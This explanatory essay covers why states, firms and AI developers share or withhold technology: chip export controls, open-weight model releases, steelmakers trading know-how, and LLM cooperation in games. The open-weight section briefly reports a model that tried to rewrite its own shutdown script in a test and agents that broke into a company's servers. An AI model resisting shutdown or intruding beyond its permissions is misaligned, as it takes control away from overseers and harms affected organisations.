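Political scientists have long argued about a broader form of the leader's problem, which is whether a state should accept a deal that makes both countries better off but benefits the other country more.

Joseph Grieco argued in "Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation" (1988) that a state often won't cooperate, even when it would benefit, if its partner would gain more. States have no world government to protect them, and a partner may later become an enemy, so they care about their position relative to others. Grieco wrote a state's utility as U = V − k(W − V), where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's and k is its sensitivity to the gap. If a gift brings the giver 2 and the recipient 10, the giver's utility is 2 − 8k, and it refuses when k is above a quarter. Grieco expected k to be low between close allies and high between adversaries.

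Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that this argument works best when there are only two states. Suppose there are eight other states besides the same giver and recipient, and they gain nothing from the deal. The giver falls 8 behind the recipient but moves 2 ahead of each of the others. If it refused the deal to avoid falling behind the recipient, it would lose its gain on the other eight. Snidal concluded that concern for relative gains does little to prevent cooperation once more than a few states of similar importance are involved. The concern remains a harder problem when two dominant powers are competing.

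Robert Powell, also in 1991, questioned where k comes from. In Powell's model, states care only about their own payoffs, but one that gains more from cooperation may be able to use its advantage to attack. If the losses from fighting are low enough to make an attack a real option, states can't sustain cooperation that brings unequal gains. If the losses are too high, the same states cooperate and ignore the gap. On this account, states worry about relative gains only when those gains could be used against them.

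Camacho and colleagues' model fits Powell's view. The leader cares only about its own consumption, yet it refuses some transfers when conflict is possible. It also accepts some that Grieco's state might reject. When the laggard starts at 20, the transfer brings the leader 8 and the laggard 21, which eliminates the leader's advantage. The leader still accepts, but Grieco's state would refuse if its k were above about 0.6.

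The patent data also slightly support Powell's view, since the gap seems to matter most where there are sanctions. But the two views are hard to tell apart in practice, because a state that can never quite rule out war has a reason to watch the gap all the time, and will behave much like the states Grieco describes.

### Advanced chips

American controls on advanced computer chips are an example of the argument applied to two large powers. A chip is a rival good, unlike a design, but it gives the buyer a capability they may be unable to produce themselves. The controls also cover related software and know-how. The United States restricted China's access in 2022 and 2023 because, according to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), such chips are critical for military advantage.

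Critics of later sales have pointed to the buyers. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that by May 2026 the US government had allowed four Chinese companies to buy 272,000 older AI chips. More than half were for Tencent, which the Pentagon had already listed as linked to China's military.

Opponents of the controls argue that withholding technology helps the rival's own industry. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made this case for years. There is some evidence for it, as Flynn, Levy and colleagues (2025) found that industries exposed to political risk from abroad innovate more, especially when the risk comes from an adversary. But a rival can innovate more without catching up. Ma, Wang and Zhu estimate that the controls slow technical progress in both countries, which suggests that China may be doing more of its own research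 and still advancing more slowly than it would with American technology.

Beijing's response is also hard to reconcile with the guns-versus-butter model, in which a laggard always accepts dual-use technology. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), China restricted imports of the H200, an older Nvidia chip that Washington had approved for sale, to encourage companies to use domestic processors. About 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026, when Nvidia announced it had stopped its licensed shipments. The model has only one period, so it omits the risk of relying on a supplier that could later cut the laggard off.

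Taken literally, Camacho and colleagues' model is a poor guide to American policy. China has about four times as many people as the United States. In the model, if conflict is certain, the leader always shares its technology with a laggard that can absorb it fully and has more than three times the leader's labour force. The leader would then produce only guns and consume the larger country's butter.

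### Conditions on use instead of refusal

A leader that fears the laggard's guns could share the technology on condition that the laggard doesn't use it for guns. If the leader could enforce the condition, the dual-use technology would in effect become civilian, and in the 2022 version of the model the leader always gains from sharing civilian technology.

A direct limit on arms would work too. If the laggard at h = 10 gets the full technology but must keep to its old 10 guns, the leader's best reply is about 35 guns. The leader then gets 120.6, up from 53.7 under a refusal, and the laggard gets 34.7, up from 23.2, so both would sign such an agreement.

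But the laggard would do even better by cheating. If it secretly makes 49 guns while the leader has only 35, its payoff rises to 68.1 and the leader's falls to 48.6. A leader that expects this won't sign without some way to enforce the limit. On these figures, even weak enforcement would be worth trying, because the leader gains 67 if the limit holds and loses only 5 if it doesn't. But in the model, defeat only means less butter, so a state that fears conquest would want much better odds that the limit will hold.

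The United States has tried attaching conditions to chip sales as well as refusing them. A January 2026 rule let companies apply to sell H200 chips to China if they met requirements that, according to Financial Express, included independent testing, checks on buyers, and a cap on sales to China and Macau of half the quantity sold to American customers. On their way to China, the chips also passed through the United States, which charged a 25 per cent tariff on them. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, argued that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology industry.

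One reason for the government to set these terms is that a bad deal harms others besides the seller. Choi and Shin (2025), in *Did US Multinationals Transfer Too Much Technology to China?*, discuss China's policy of requiring foreign companies to form joint ventures, which encouraged those companies to transfer technology. They quote an observation that one American company can gain from such a deal while its American competitors lose. A deal can also harm security, since the seller gets the revenue but the whole country faces any extra weapons that result.

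A rule that took effect in November 2026 goes further by regulating how companies use chips after export. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre anywhere in the world may need a licence if it gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power, even on chips it installed earlier. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips.

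Enforcement is the weak point. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. The controls also have a legal problem. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its export rules. Congress may tighten the controls further. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders have agreed to add three bills on chips and chip-making equipment to the annual defence bill. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bills, wants every exported chip to carry a tag that shows which country it goes to.

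Conditions on use are therefore a plausible substitute for refusal where the leader can detect a breach and respond to it. With hardware, it has some chance of doing both, because inspectors can count chips and the buyer will want replacements and newer models. Rented computing power is even easier to withdraw, although the provider may not know what its customer is computing. Know-how is much harder to control this way. The leader can't take it back, so it would have to withhold something else the laggard will still need, such as specialised equipment or the next version of the design.

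## Releasing technology to everyone

An agent that publishes a technology gives up most of its control over how others use it. It doesn't choose the recipients and may never learn who they are, as when it broadcasts a design to other stars. Yet firms publish designs, programmers publish code, and AI companies publish models that were expensive to train.

Publishing a technology, like any free gift, is worthwhile if S exceeds K. But S now covers the effect of everyone having the technology, so one dangerous rival can make publishing a mistake even if a thousand other users are harmless.

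### Reasons to publish

If rivals will soon work out a process themselves, say within a month, the giver loses only a month's lead by publishing it. That removes the main reason for secrecy, but the giver still needs a reason to publish, such as altruism or the expectation of a later return. The giver may also keep part of its lead after publishing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that copying an idea takes time and effort, so its originator can have an effective monopoly for a while even after telling everyone.

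Those who release a technology may later benefit from other people's improvements to it. As in Keohane's diffuse reciprocity, this return comes from a group instead of a chosen partner. *Collected Papers of Eric von Hippel* describes a 2003 model by Harhoff, Henkel and von Hippel of "free revealing", in which users openly show others the improvements they have made to a product. A manufacturer can then refine an improvement and sell it to everybody, including the user's competitors. The model implies that revealing benefits the user under realistic conditions.

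A common standard can enlarge the market for everyone who makes a product. *Cooperation Between Rivals* (von Hippel, 1988) gives the examples of computer networks and compact discs, where manufacturers had to share some know-how to agree on a standard. Manufacturers who share know-how this way benefit from the extra customers, even if no one returns the favor.

Publishing can also build a reputation. A programmer who gives away good code demonstrates skill to potential employers. This return is also deferred, but it goes mainly to the individual. According to Bostrom, AI companies had their own reason to allow publishing, because talented researchers preferred employers that let them publish.

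A giver may also sell something that becomes more valuable when the technology is free. Bostrom's examples are a software firm that gives away a program and sells technical support for it, and a mining company whose new technique lets it mine ore it already owns. Some of these commercial returns arrive quickly.

Finally, bargaining with each user may cost more than it brings in. Suppose 1,000 people would each pay at most 5 for a program, and each licence costs the owner 8 to negotiate. The owner would lose 3 on each sale, so the choice is between publishing the program and keeping it private. The owner would still need some other return, or some altruism, to prefer publishing.

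Altruism is hard to detect because an altruist and a patient investor may publish the same thing. Even help that looks selfless can benefit the helper. Lakhani and von Hippel studied volunteers who answered questions about Apache, a free web server program. According to von Hippel's summary, 98 per cent of the volunteers' effort brought them direct learning benefits.

### The ironmakers of Cleveland

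The economic historian Robert Allen called open sharing among competitors "collective invention" in a 1983 paper of that title. He studied ironmakers in England's Cleveland district between 1850 and 1875, who saved energy by building taller furnaces and blowing hotter air into them. At least some of the firms that reached new furnace heights or temperatures reported their designs and results in print and at professional societies, which let existing and potential competitors learn from them.

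Von Hippel reports that Allen found this "extremely puzzling". If the industry was competitive, faster technical progress would lower the price of iron and the firm's income with it. Allen suggested that the firms may have wanted to publicise their achievements even if this reduced their profits, that they may have been unable to keep the secret, or that special conditions may have made openness profitable. Von Hippel thought these explanations did not solve the puzzle.

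Von Hippel suggested that the ironmakers were trading know-how. Engineers in American steel minimills swapped it with selected colleagues at rival firms and kept it from everyone else. The Cleveland firms may have done the same, and published only what had lost its value as a secret. This would remove the puzzle, but it is hard to check because written records seldom show what a firm held back. Von Hippel offered no direct evidence of withholding in Cleveland, and later credited Allen's paper with starting systematic thinking about intentional open revealing.

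Bessen and Nuvolari, in *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents* (2019), accept that firms did share technology but argue that sharing cost them little. Suppose an old process makes a ton of iron for 10 and a new one makes it for 6, plus 1 for capital. Few people know how to build and run the new equipment, so its owners can't yet supply the whole market. Producers using the old process still set the price at 10, and those using the new one earn 3 per ton.

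Now one of the new producers finds a way to cut its cost from 6 to 5, which raises its profit to 4. If it tells the other new producers, their profit also rises to 4, and the inventor loses nothing because the price stays at 10. But once the new process has replaced the old one, competition pushes the price down to 7. An inventor that keeps the improvement secret then earns 1 per ton, while one that shares it earns nothing because the price falls to 6. Firms should therefore share while the two processes coexist and stop when the old one disappears.

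American weaving fits this pattern well. William Gilmour, a mechanic, had a power loom running in 1817. He didn't patent it, and he let another mechanic have the drawings for $10. Over the next two decades, mills shared many improvements while competing with handlooms and British imports, and the labour needed for a yard of coarse cloth fell from about 40 minutes to 8. Power looms had replaced handlooms by 1833, and inventors patented all the significant inventions of the 1840s and 1850s.

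The Boston Manufacturing Company at first licensed its patent for a single fee of $15 per loom, but a loom in its own mill earned more than $200 a year. It decided that its mechanics were better employed building looms for itself and closely related firms, and dropped the licensing programme.

The model fits Bessemer steel, which replaced iron in American rails, less well. Sharing there ended in 1877, when steel had only 57 per cent of the market. Bessen and Nuvolari also acknowledge that the model doesn't fully explain why an inventor would share for free. Sharing may do the inventor no harm, but in the example the inventor would earn more by charging its rival 0.5 per ton for the improvement. Free sharing is the better choice only if licences are costly to negotiate or the inventor expects enough in return.

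### A gift to everyone with a condition attached

Developers can publish software and still keep some control over it. Open-source licences let anyone read, change and pass on a program's source code, the text that programmers write. A copyleft licence, such as the GNU General Public License, also requires anyone who distributes a changed version to release its source code on the same terms.

Copyleft is a conditional transfer with an unlimited number of recipients. Recipients don't pay or negotiate, but they accept a rule about their later conduct. The author still holds the copyright and can sue anyone who breaks the rule. The rule is narrower than a duty to give something back, because a company that changes the program only for its own use can keep the changes private.

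Permissive licences, such as the MIT licence, require little more than a copyright notice. A recipient may put the code into a closed product and sell it. This is close to an unconditional gift, and it attracts companies that would avoid copyleft. It also gives them a stronger incentive to withhold their own improvements.

### When the follower can profit by withholding

*Private-Collective Innovation and the Fragility of Knowledge Sharing* (Gächter, von Krogh and Haefliger, 2006) studies how that gain affects sharing before any community exists to encourage it. In the paper's game, a leader decides whether to share or conceal its knowledge. The follower sees this choice before making its own.

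Each player starts with a base payoff of 10 and gains 20 if the other shares, with no deduction for sharing its own knowledge. A player that receives knowledge while concealing its own also gets a reward of 0, 10, 20 or 30, because it can sell a product that combines the two. The reward can differ between the players.

| Leader's choice | Follower's choice | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
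| Share | Share | 30 | 30 |
| Share | Conceal | 10 | 30 + follower's reward |
| Conceal | Share | 30 + leader's reward | 10 |
| Conceal | Conceal | 10 | 10 |

Mutual concealment is always an equilibrium because a player's sharing benefits only the other side, so neither can do better by changing its choice alone. If the follower will conceal whatever the leader does, the leader gets 10 whether it shares or not. If the leader conceals, the follower also gets 10 either way.

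Mutual sharing is an equilibrium only if the follower's reward for concealing is zero. Once the leader has shared, the follower gets 30 by sharing and 30 plus the reward by concealing, so it will conceal if there is any reward. The leader's reward is less of an obstacle. A leader that could earn 60 by concealing while the follower shares will still share if it expects the follower to match its choice, since it then gets 30 by sharing and 10 by concealing.

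Even with no reward, the follower is only indifferent between sharing and concealing, so sharing is fragile. If sharing reduced the sharer's payoff by 1, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma played in turns, and self-interested players would both conceal.

Gächter and colleagues consider open-source licences an elegant solution, because a follower that can't legally sell the leader's code in a closed product gains nothing by withholding. This is a good argument for copyleft, but it doesn't apply to permissive licences, which allow such sales.

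### What students did in the laboratory

Gächter and colleagues ran the game with 228 undergraduates in St. Gallen and Zurich. Each student kept one role for 16 games, which covered every combination of the two rewards. The screens called the choices "left" and "right" and didn't mention knowledge. Followers chose a reply to each of the leader's possible moves, and nobody saw any results until the end. The students made 3,616 decisions if a follower's two replies count as one. (That is slightly fewer than 228 × 16, and the published percentages fit 114 leaders and 112 followers.)

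The table gives the results of seven of the games as percentages. The last column is the chance that both members of a randomly matched pair would share.

| Leader's reward | Follower's reward | Leaders who shared | Followers who shared after sharing | Followers who shared after concealment | Both share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 84 | 73 | 46 | 62 |
| 10 | 0 | 61 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| 30 | 0 | 45 | 74 | 40 | 33 |
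| 0 | 10 | 55 | 29 | 43 | 16 |
| 0 | 30 | 42 | 13 | 46 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 34 | 20 | 47 | 7 |
| 30 | 30 | 18 | 12 | 41 | 2 |

The follower's reward had the largest effect on mutual sharing. Raising it from 0 to 10 reduced the chance of mutual sharing from 62 to 16 per cent, while the same increase in the leader's reward reduced it only to 42 per cent. Leaders seem to have anticipated this, as they shared less when followers had more to gain by withholding.

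Still, 20 to 29 per cent of followers gave up a reward of 10 to return the leader's favour, and 10 to 14 per cent gave up a reward of 30. Purely self-interested players would never do this. Gächter and colleagues suggest that some students disliked being ahead of the leader or cared about the pair's total payoff. Concern for the total can't explain sharing when the reward is 30, because the pair then gets 70 if the follower conceals and only 60 if both share.

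When the leader concealed, followers still shared 45 per cent of the time on average, which gave the leader at least 20 and the follower nothing. This looks generous too, but it is harder to interpret, because followers lost nothing by sharing and the rate was not statistically different from the 50 per cent expected if they chose at random.

The percentages also imply that even a leader with no altruism could gain by sharing first. With both rewards at zero, a leader could expect 24.6 points from sharing and 19.1 from concealing. When the follower's reward was 10, a leader could expect less from sharing (15.7 points) than from concealing (18.6), yet 55 per cent of leaders still shared.

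The students were playing for only about 15 Swiss francs each, had no knowledge of their own to protect, and couldn't build a reputation. The experiment is therefore better evidence that small rewards for withholding discourage sharing than of how often real inventors share.

### Open-weight AI models

AI companies now face a similar choice with their models. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. A company can keep them on its own servers and sell access, or publish them so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model.

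Bostrom gave an early analysis of openness in AI, covering source code, research and finished systems. Bostrom expected that, in the short term, openness would spread useful techniques and probably speed up progress. Bostrom worried mainly about the final stage of a race to build superintelligent AI. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them. A leading developer that needs six more months to make its system safe could then lose its lead to a less careful one. But openness also makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits. Bostrom favoured openness about safety techniques and goals, and was much less sure about openness in source code, science and capabilities.

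Rivals have used what others released. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, many Chinese laboratories initially built their models on Meta's open-weight model, Llama. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. Bostrom feared a race this close, although published research and staff changing employers also help followers catch up.

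Publishing weights doesn't transfer everything a developer knows, however. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data. Recipients can use and adapt such a model but can't rebuild it from scratch, so the developer keeps to itself some of the know-how needed to build the next model.

Developers mostly explain their releases by pointing to the benefits for others. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in August 2026 against letting a few companies or institutions control superintelligence, as Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model* reports. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, says that open weights speed up research, encourage innovation and let outsiders inspect how models behave, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

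In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging governments not to ban open weights. They argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a case that supports this argument. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the safeguards on closed models blocked Hugging Face's investigation, so it used open models instead. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, didn't sign the letter.

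Many of these companies also have something to sell alongside a free model. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* (2026) reports an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, which links Nvidia's open models to its chips, IBM's to its consulting and software, and Alibaba's and Google's to their cloud services. These companies could have published their models without any altruism, though this doesn't make their public arguments insincere. DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese start-up, are harder to explain this way. RedMonk considers their finances more precarious and points to Chinese state support, including a fund of about $8 billion.

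### Developers add conditions

Several developers became less open in 2025 and 2026. Meta, which had published Llama, at first kept the weights of Muse Spark closed. According to @IT, Moonshot tightened its licence between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. Alibaba released a smaller Qwen model under a permissive licence but restricted commercial use of a much larger one. The delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights also grew, and RedMonk found that the reasons for the delay were shifting from safety reviews to commercial decisions.

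Meta has since partly reversed course. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release of a model with 816 billion parameters in October. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* explains that developers can use it without an upfront fee, but a business with more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign a separate agreement before selling access to it as a service. Meta avoids bargaining with thousands of small users and can still charge the few worth negotiating with. It also stops large cloud companies from collecting a reward like the one for withholding in Gächter and colleagues' game.

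Such conditions may be harder to enforce than those on software. @IT notes that lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers model weights. If it doesn't, a developer would have to rely on contract terms, which may not bind someone who got the weights from a third party.

In July 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called open source an unshakable principle that applied even to the strongest models, according to Russian accounts quoted in AiF's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?* (2026). But on 3 December the company published a safety policy that lets it withhold weights it considers too risky. It will test models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and models approved for its own servers will need separate approval before public release.

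The policy compares each new model with the strongest one already available to download. This is a sensible way to estimate a release's harm, because a model weaker than existing open ones adds little to what an attacker can do. A stronger model could add a great deal, and anyone who downloads its weights can leave out the safeguards that a company can run on its own servers. According to ChinaTechNews, a test by Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12 per cent with them.

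## Exchanging know-how in repeated dealings

A firm that doesn't want to publish its know-how may still share it with a few rivals that can help it in return. For example, an engineer with a faulty machine phones a colleague at a competing firm, gets the answer and owes a favour. The firms sign no contract, so the colleague has to rely on the engineer returning the favour in order to get more help later.

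### Von Hippel's model

Von Hippel modeled such trades as a game between two firms, each with one unit of know-how that the other lacks. A firm earns R (the shared-use value) from a unit even if its trading partner also has it, and an extra ΔR (the exclusivity value) as long as the partner lacks it. Suppose a way of saving fuel earns a steel mill 10 even if its rival uses it too, and another 4 if the rival doesn't. Then R = 10 and ΔR = 4, and the rival's unit has the same values.

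If both firms share, each gets 2R from two units of know-how that the other also has. If neither shares, each gets R + ΔR from exclusive use of its own unit. If only one shares, it gets R, while the other gets 2R + ΔR from the shared unit and exclusive use of its own.

| | Partner shares | Partner withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Firm shares | 2R = 20 | R = 10 |
| Firm withholds | 2R + ΔR = 24 | R + ΔR = 14 |

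A firm earns 4 more by withholding, whatever its partner does. But each firm earns 20 if both share and only 14 if both withhold, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

Trading makes sense only if R is greater than ΔR, because otherwise the 2R a firm gets by trading is no better than the R + ΔR it gets by not trading. The usual definition of a prisoner's dilemma also requires that steady cooperation beat taking turns at cheating, and this condition too reduces to R > ΔR. Taking turns would bring a firm 24 in one round and 10 in the next, an average of 17, compared with 20 from steady cooperation. If ΔR were 12, each firm would get 20 by trading and 22 by not trading, so the two would have no reason to start.

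### How patient the firms must be

Suppose both firms come up with a new unit every round, and neither will ever deal again with a partner that has cheated. A cheat gains ΔR in the current round. In every later round it gets R + ΔR instead of 2R, a loss of R − ΔR. If δ is the discount factor, those later losses are worth δ(R − ΔR)/(1 − δ) now, so cheating doesn't pay if

ΔR ≤ δ(R − ΔR)/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ ΔR/R

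In the example, a firm that cheats gains 4 once and then loses 6 in every later round, so the firms can keep trading if δ is at least 0.4. If ΔR were 9, δ would have to be at least 0.9.

The threat to stop dealing is credible, unlike a threat to withhold a gift that would benefit the giver. If one firm expects the other to withhold know-how, its best choice is to do the same.

Refusing ever to deal again is a harsh response to what may have been a misunderstanding, and a milder rule deters cheating just as well. Under this rule, a cheat can restore the exchange by sharing for one round and getting nothing back. It then earns R instead of 2R in that round, a loss with a present value of δR. Cheating brings no net gain if δR is at least ΔR. This is the same condition as before, and it also makes the cheat willing to accept the penalty.

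### Why new know-how has to keep coming

A mill has to keep buying scrap steel, but once it has learned how to protect its furnace lining, it doesn't need to be taught again, and the firm that taught it can't take the knowledge back. If the mill cheats, the firm can only withhold know-how that the mill doesn't have yet, so the exchange depends on both sides continuing to invent.

The threat weakens as the firms invent more slowly. If a firm has a yearly discount factor of 0.9 and the two firms have something new to trade only every m years, the discount factor between trades is 0.9^m, which stays above the threshold of 0.4 for gaps of up to eight years. With ΔR = 9, the threshold is high enough that even a two-year gap is too long.

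The exchange also fails if both firms know when it will end, because it unravels backwards from the last round, as a giver's reputation for firmness does. *Dynamic Information Sharing and Punishment Strategies* (Ntemos, Pikramenos and Kalouptsidis, 2021) proves a similar result for two agents that track a changing situation, where each can send the other its observations at some loss to itself. The agents never share if the game has a known end. If it has no end, the threat of losing the other's observations can sustain sharing, but only when the agents hold certain beliefs about the situation, since an observation is worth less to an agent that is already fairly sure.

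A single decisive invention can also end an exchange. With R = 10, ΔR = 4 and δ = 0.9, all future trading is worth 54 to each firm. A firm that discovers something with an exclusivity value of 100 does better to keep the discovery to itself, even if its partner never trades with it again. If the invention would drive the partner out of business, the future exchange is worth even less.

Partners can avoid this problem by agreeing that some know-how is off limits. The engineers in von Hippel's study refused requests for information that seemed vital to their own firm but answered other requests. Aerospace engineers said they shared most know-how freely, but stopped when a competition for an important government contract approached and started again after the award. In *Cooperation Between Competing Firms* (1986), von Hippel described a similar pattern among oil company geologists, who stopped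 trading data on a piece of land a few weeks before firms bid for the drilling rights.

The model explains both cases by a temporary rise in ΔR. A competent rival can normally work out the answer itself or hire a contractor to collect the data, so exclusive access is worth little. Just before a deadline, the rival has no time for either. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from interviews, and nobody measured R or ΔR.

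### Steelmakers that help their rivals

Von Hippel's main evidence came from American minimills, which make steel from scrap in electric furnaces. The study covered 11 of about 40 producers, and managers at 10 of them said they routinely traded know-how they considered proprietary, sometimes with direct rivals. Some had trained a competitor's workers for free or sent their own staff to help it set up unfamiliar equipment.

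Managers stressed that they expected something back. Chaparral, one of the largest producers, refused visits from firms that didn't open their own plants to its people. Firms tried to keep a rough balance, but nobody kept exact accounts or insisted on an immediate return.

Quanex was the exception. It allowed no plant visits and believed it had nothing to learn from the minimills, though some minimills disagreed. It also said its real competitors were specialty steel makers, among whom secrecy was normal.

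Von Hippel sampled the four largest producers and six others chosen at random, then added Quanex because other firms had named it as unusual, so ten out of 11 isn't an estimate of how common trading was. All ten firms in the original sample traded, which is striking, but the sample is small. Von Hippel could check who had invented what by asking several firms, but had to rely on the managers' accounts of trading.

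An engineer may also give away something the firm would rather keep. One mill earned an extra $140 a ton because only it could roll a particular shape of steel. After several years, its production staff explained the method to a competitor at an industry meeting, and its sales department was furious. Engineers who help people at other firms may also be improving their own chances of a job there.

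In von Hippel's pilot interviews in other industries, trading seemed common in aerospace and among makers of waferboard, a wood product similar to plywood, but rare or absent among powdered-metal firms. IBM, Kraft and Procter & Gamble appeared to suppress it, while smaller firms in the same businesses were less strict.

Von Hippel suggested that large innovators may already have all the know-how they need, or may want to protect their lead. If a firm with 30 units of know-how swaps 10 units with a rival that has only 10, they end up with 40 and 20, so the leader goes from having three times as much as its rival to having twice as much. States have the same concern about relative gains. The leading minimills still traded, but they chose partners with as much to offer as they had.

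### Why managers grant or refuse a request

Companies often treat informal sharing of know-how as a leak. Schrader (1990), in *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms*, tested whether employees were leaking know-how or trading it in their firm's interest. In 1987 Schrader sent a questionnaire to 477 technical managers at 127 American minimill and specialty steel companies and got 294 usable replies. Of the managers who gave these replies, 83 per cent said they had given technical information to someone at another steel firm in the past year.

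Schrader asked half the managers about the last request they had granted and the other half about the last one they had refused. They described 119 transfers and 85 refusals. Another 43 managers in the second group had no refusal to describe.

Transfers and refusals differed most clearly in whether the manager expected the decision to affect the other person's willingness to help later. In 73 per cent of transfers, the manager thought that helping had improved the chance of getting information in return. In 32 per cent of refusals, the manager thought that refusing had reduced it. Managers were also more likely to help someone with a lot of technical knowledge, who would have more to offer them later.

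Managers were also less willing to help a direct competitor or to reveal know-how that was important to their own firm, and more willing if the other person could easily have found the answer elsewhere. In von Hippel's terms, they were more willing to share when ΔR was low. Still, about 29 per cent of transfers went to firms that were probably competitors. Friendship had no significant effect on the decision, although it may have influenced whom people asked.

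This is better evidence of reciprocity than the minimill interviews, because it compares actual decisions rather than managers' statements of their general policy. But it still relies on managers' memories, and a manager who had helped a friend might later describe it as a good investment. Managers at firms that took part in informal exchange rated their firm's economic success at 5.8 out of 7 on average, against 4.7 at firms that didn't. The difference doesn't show that trading made firms successful, since successful firms also make more attractive partners.

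### Expelling a cheat from the group

A group of firms can punish a cheat by expelling it while the rest go on trading, or the whole group can stop. Eaton and Eswaran (1997), in *Technology-Trading Coalitions in Supergames*, found that expulsion sustains trading better. (A supergame is a game that the same players repeat.)

A likely reason is that an expelled firm has to compete with rivals that are still learning from one another. Suppose a firm that cheats would gain 4 at once and lose 6 in every later round if all trading stopped. If it is expelled instead and loses another 2 a round because its rivals keep improving, its loss rises to 8 a round, and the discount factor needed to deter cheating falls from 0.4 to about 0.33. Expulsion is also easier to carry out, because the loyal members can punish the cheat without giving up their own trade.

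Expulsion works only if the other members find out who cheated and don't privately share know-how with the cheat. Schrader heard that news of uncooperative behaviour spread fast in the steel industry. Managers also described a norm against passing on what another firm had told them. Someone who had learned a technique could mention it, but was supposed to refer others to the original source for the details. This kept know-how from spreading to everyone and let the firm that had developed it receive the favours given in return.

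Eaton and Eswaran also found that firms may form small coalitions, whose members can share know-how with one another and keep an advantage over everyone else. Von Hippel gave the example of semiconductor firms that might trade know-how within the United States or within Japan, but not between the two countries.

### When the next idea depends on the last

The threat to stop trading deters cheating only if firms can detect it. A firm that gives bad advice, or pretends to have no answer, may go undetected for a long time. But two rivals may still have a reason to be honest if neither can develop the next idea without hearing the other's last one.

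Suppose two firms take turns improving a production method. When one reveals an idea, the other has a probability p of finding an improvement that builds on it. Each new idea is worth a fraction b of the one before. The firms compete for a fraction c of their customers, and each firm has the rest of its own customers to itself. Lower costs raise a firm's profit from the customers it has to itself, but it profits from the customers they compete for only if its costs are lower than its rival's.

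A firm with a new idea worth v can keep it and earn v, since the idea lowers its costs for all its customers and its rival doesn't have it. If the firm reveals the idea, it earns nothing extra on shared customers, but the conversation may produce more ideas. Their expected total value, including the first, is v(1 + pb + p²b² + …), or v/(1 − pb). The firm earns this only on the share 1 − c of its customers, so it shares if

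(1 − c)/(1 − pb) ≥ 1, or equivalently pb ≥ c

With p = 0.8 and b = 0.9, the firms keep exchanging ideas if they share at most 72 per cent of their customers. Neither has to punish a lie, because a firm that lies withholds the idea its rival needs to find the next one, and so cannot learn that next idea from the rival. If the rival could find the next idea anyway, a liar would lose nothing, and honest exchange would break down.

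The same reasoning suggests that the best ideas will spread least. A firm that has learned a lot from one partner has a large advantage over a third firm, and would lose more by sharing what it knows than it could hope to gain in return. Half-developed ideas may therefore spread to many firms, while finished ones stay with the few that worked on them.

### Whether AI agents reciprocate

AI agents don't inherit the steel industry's norms, and in experiments models differ greatly in how they treat a partner that has cooperated. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 language models on 38 games. In ten-round games such as the prisoner's dilemma, the models were given the full history of play and told which round would be the last. The table shows the cooperation rates of three of the models, in per cent.

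| Model | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected | In the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5 | 2.8 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 | under 2.7 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro both reciprocated, but only Gemini 3 Pro reliably defected in the last round. Its behaviour fits the idea of building a reputation for as long as it is useful. Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperated even when it could no longer gain from doing so, which people do only 10 to 20 per cent of the time. GPT-5 Nano defected almost regardless of what its partner did. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated less often after its partner cooperated (14 per cent of the time) than after its partner defected (22 per cent).

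These figures may not hold for newer models. Cooperation fell from 50 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8 per cent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash. Size also matters, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 per cent of the time. The strongest models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination, so their individual scores are imprecise.

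Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, found that language models played well more consistently in a tournament against 240 established strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models did about as well as the best of those strategies and sometimes better. They tended to start by cooperating, retaliate when provoked and then forgive, and they adjusted within a few rounds when an opponent changed strategy.

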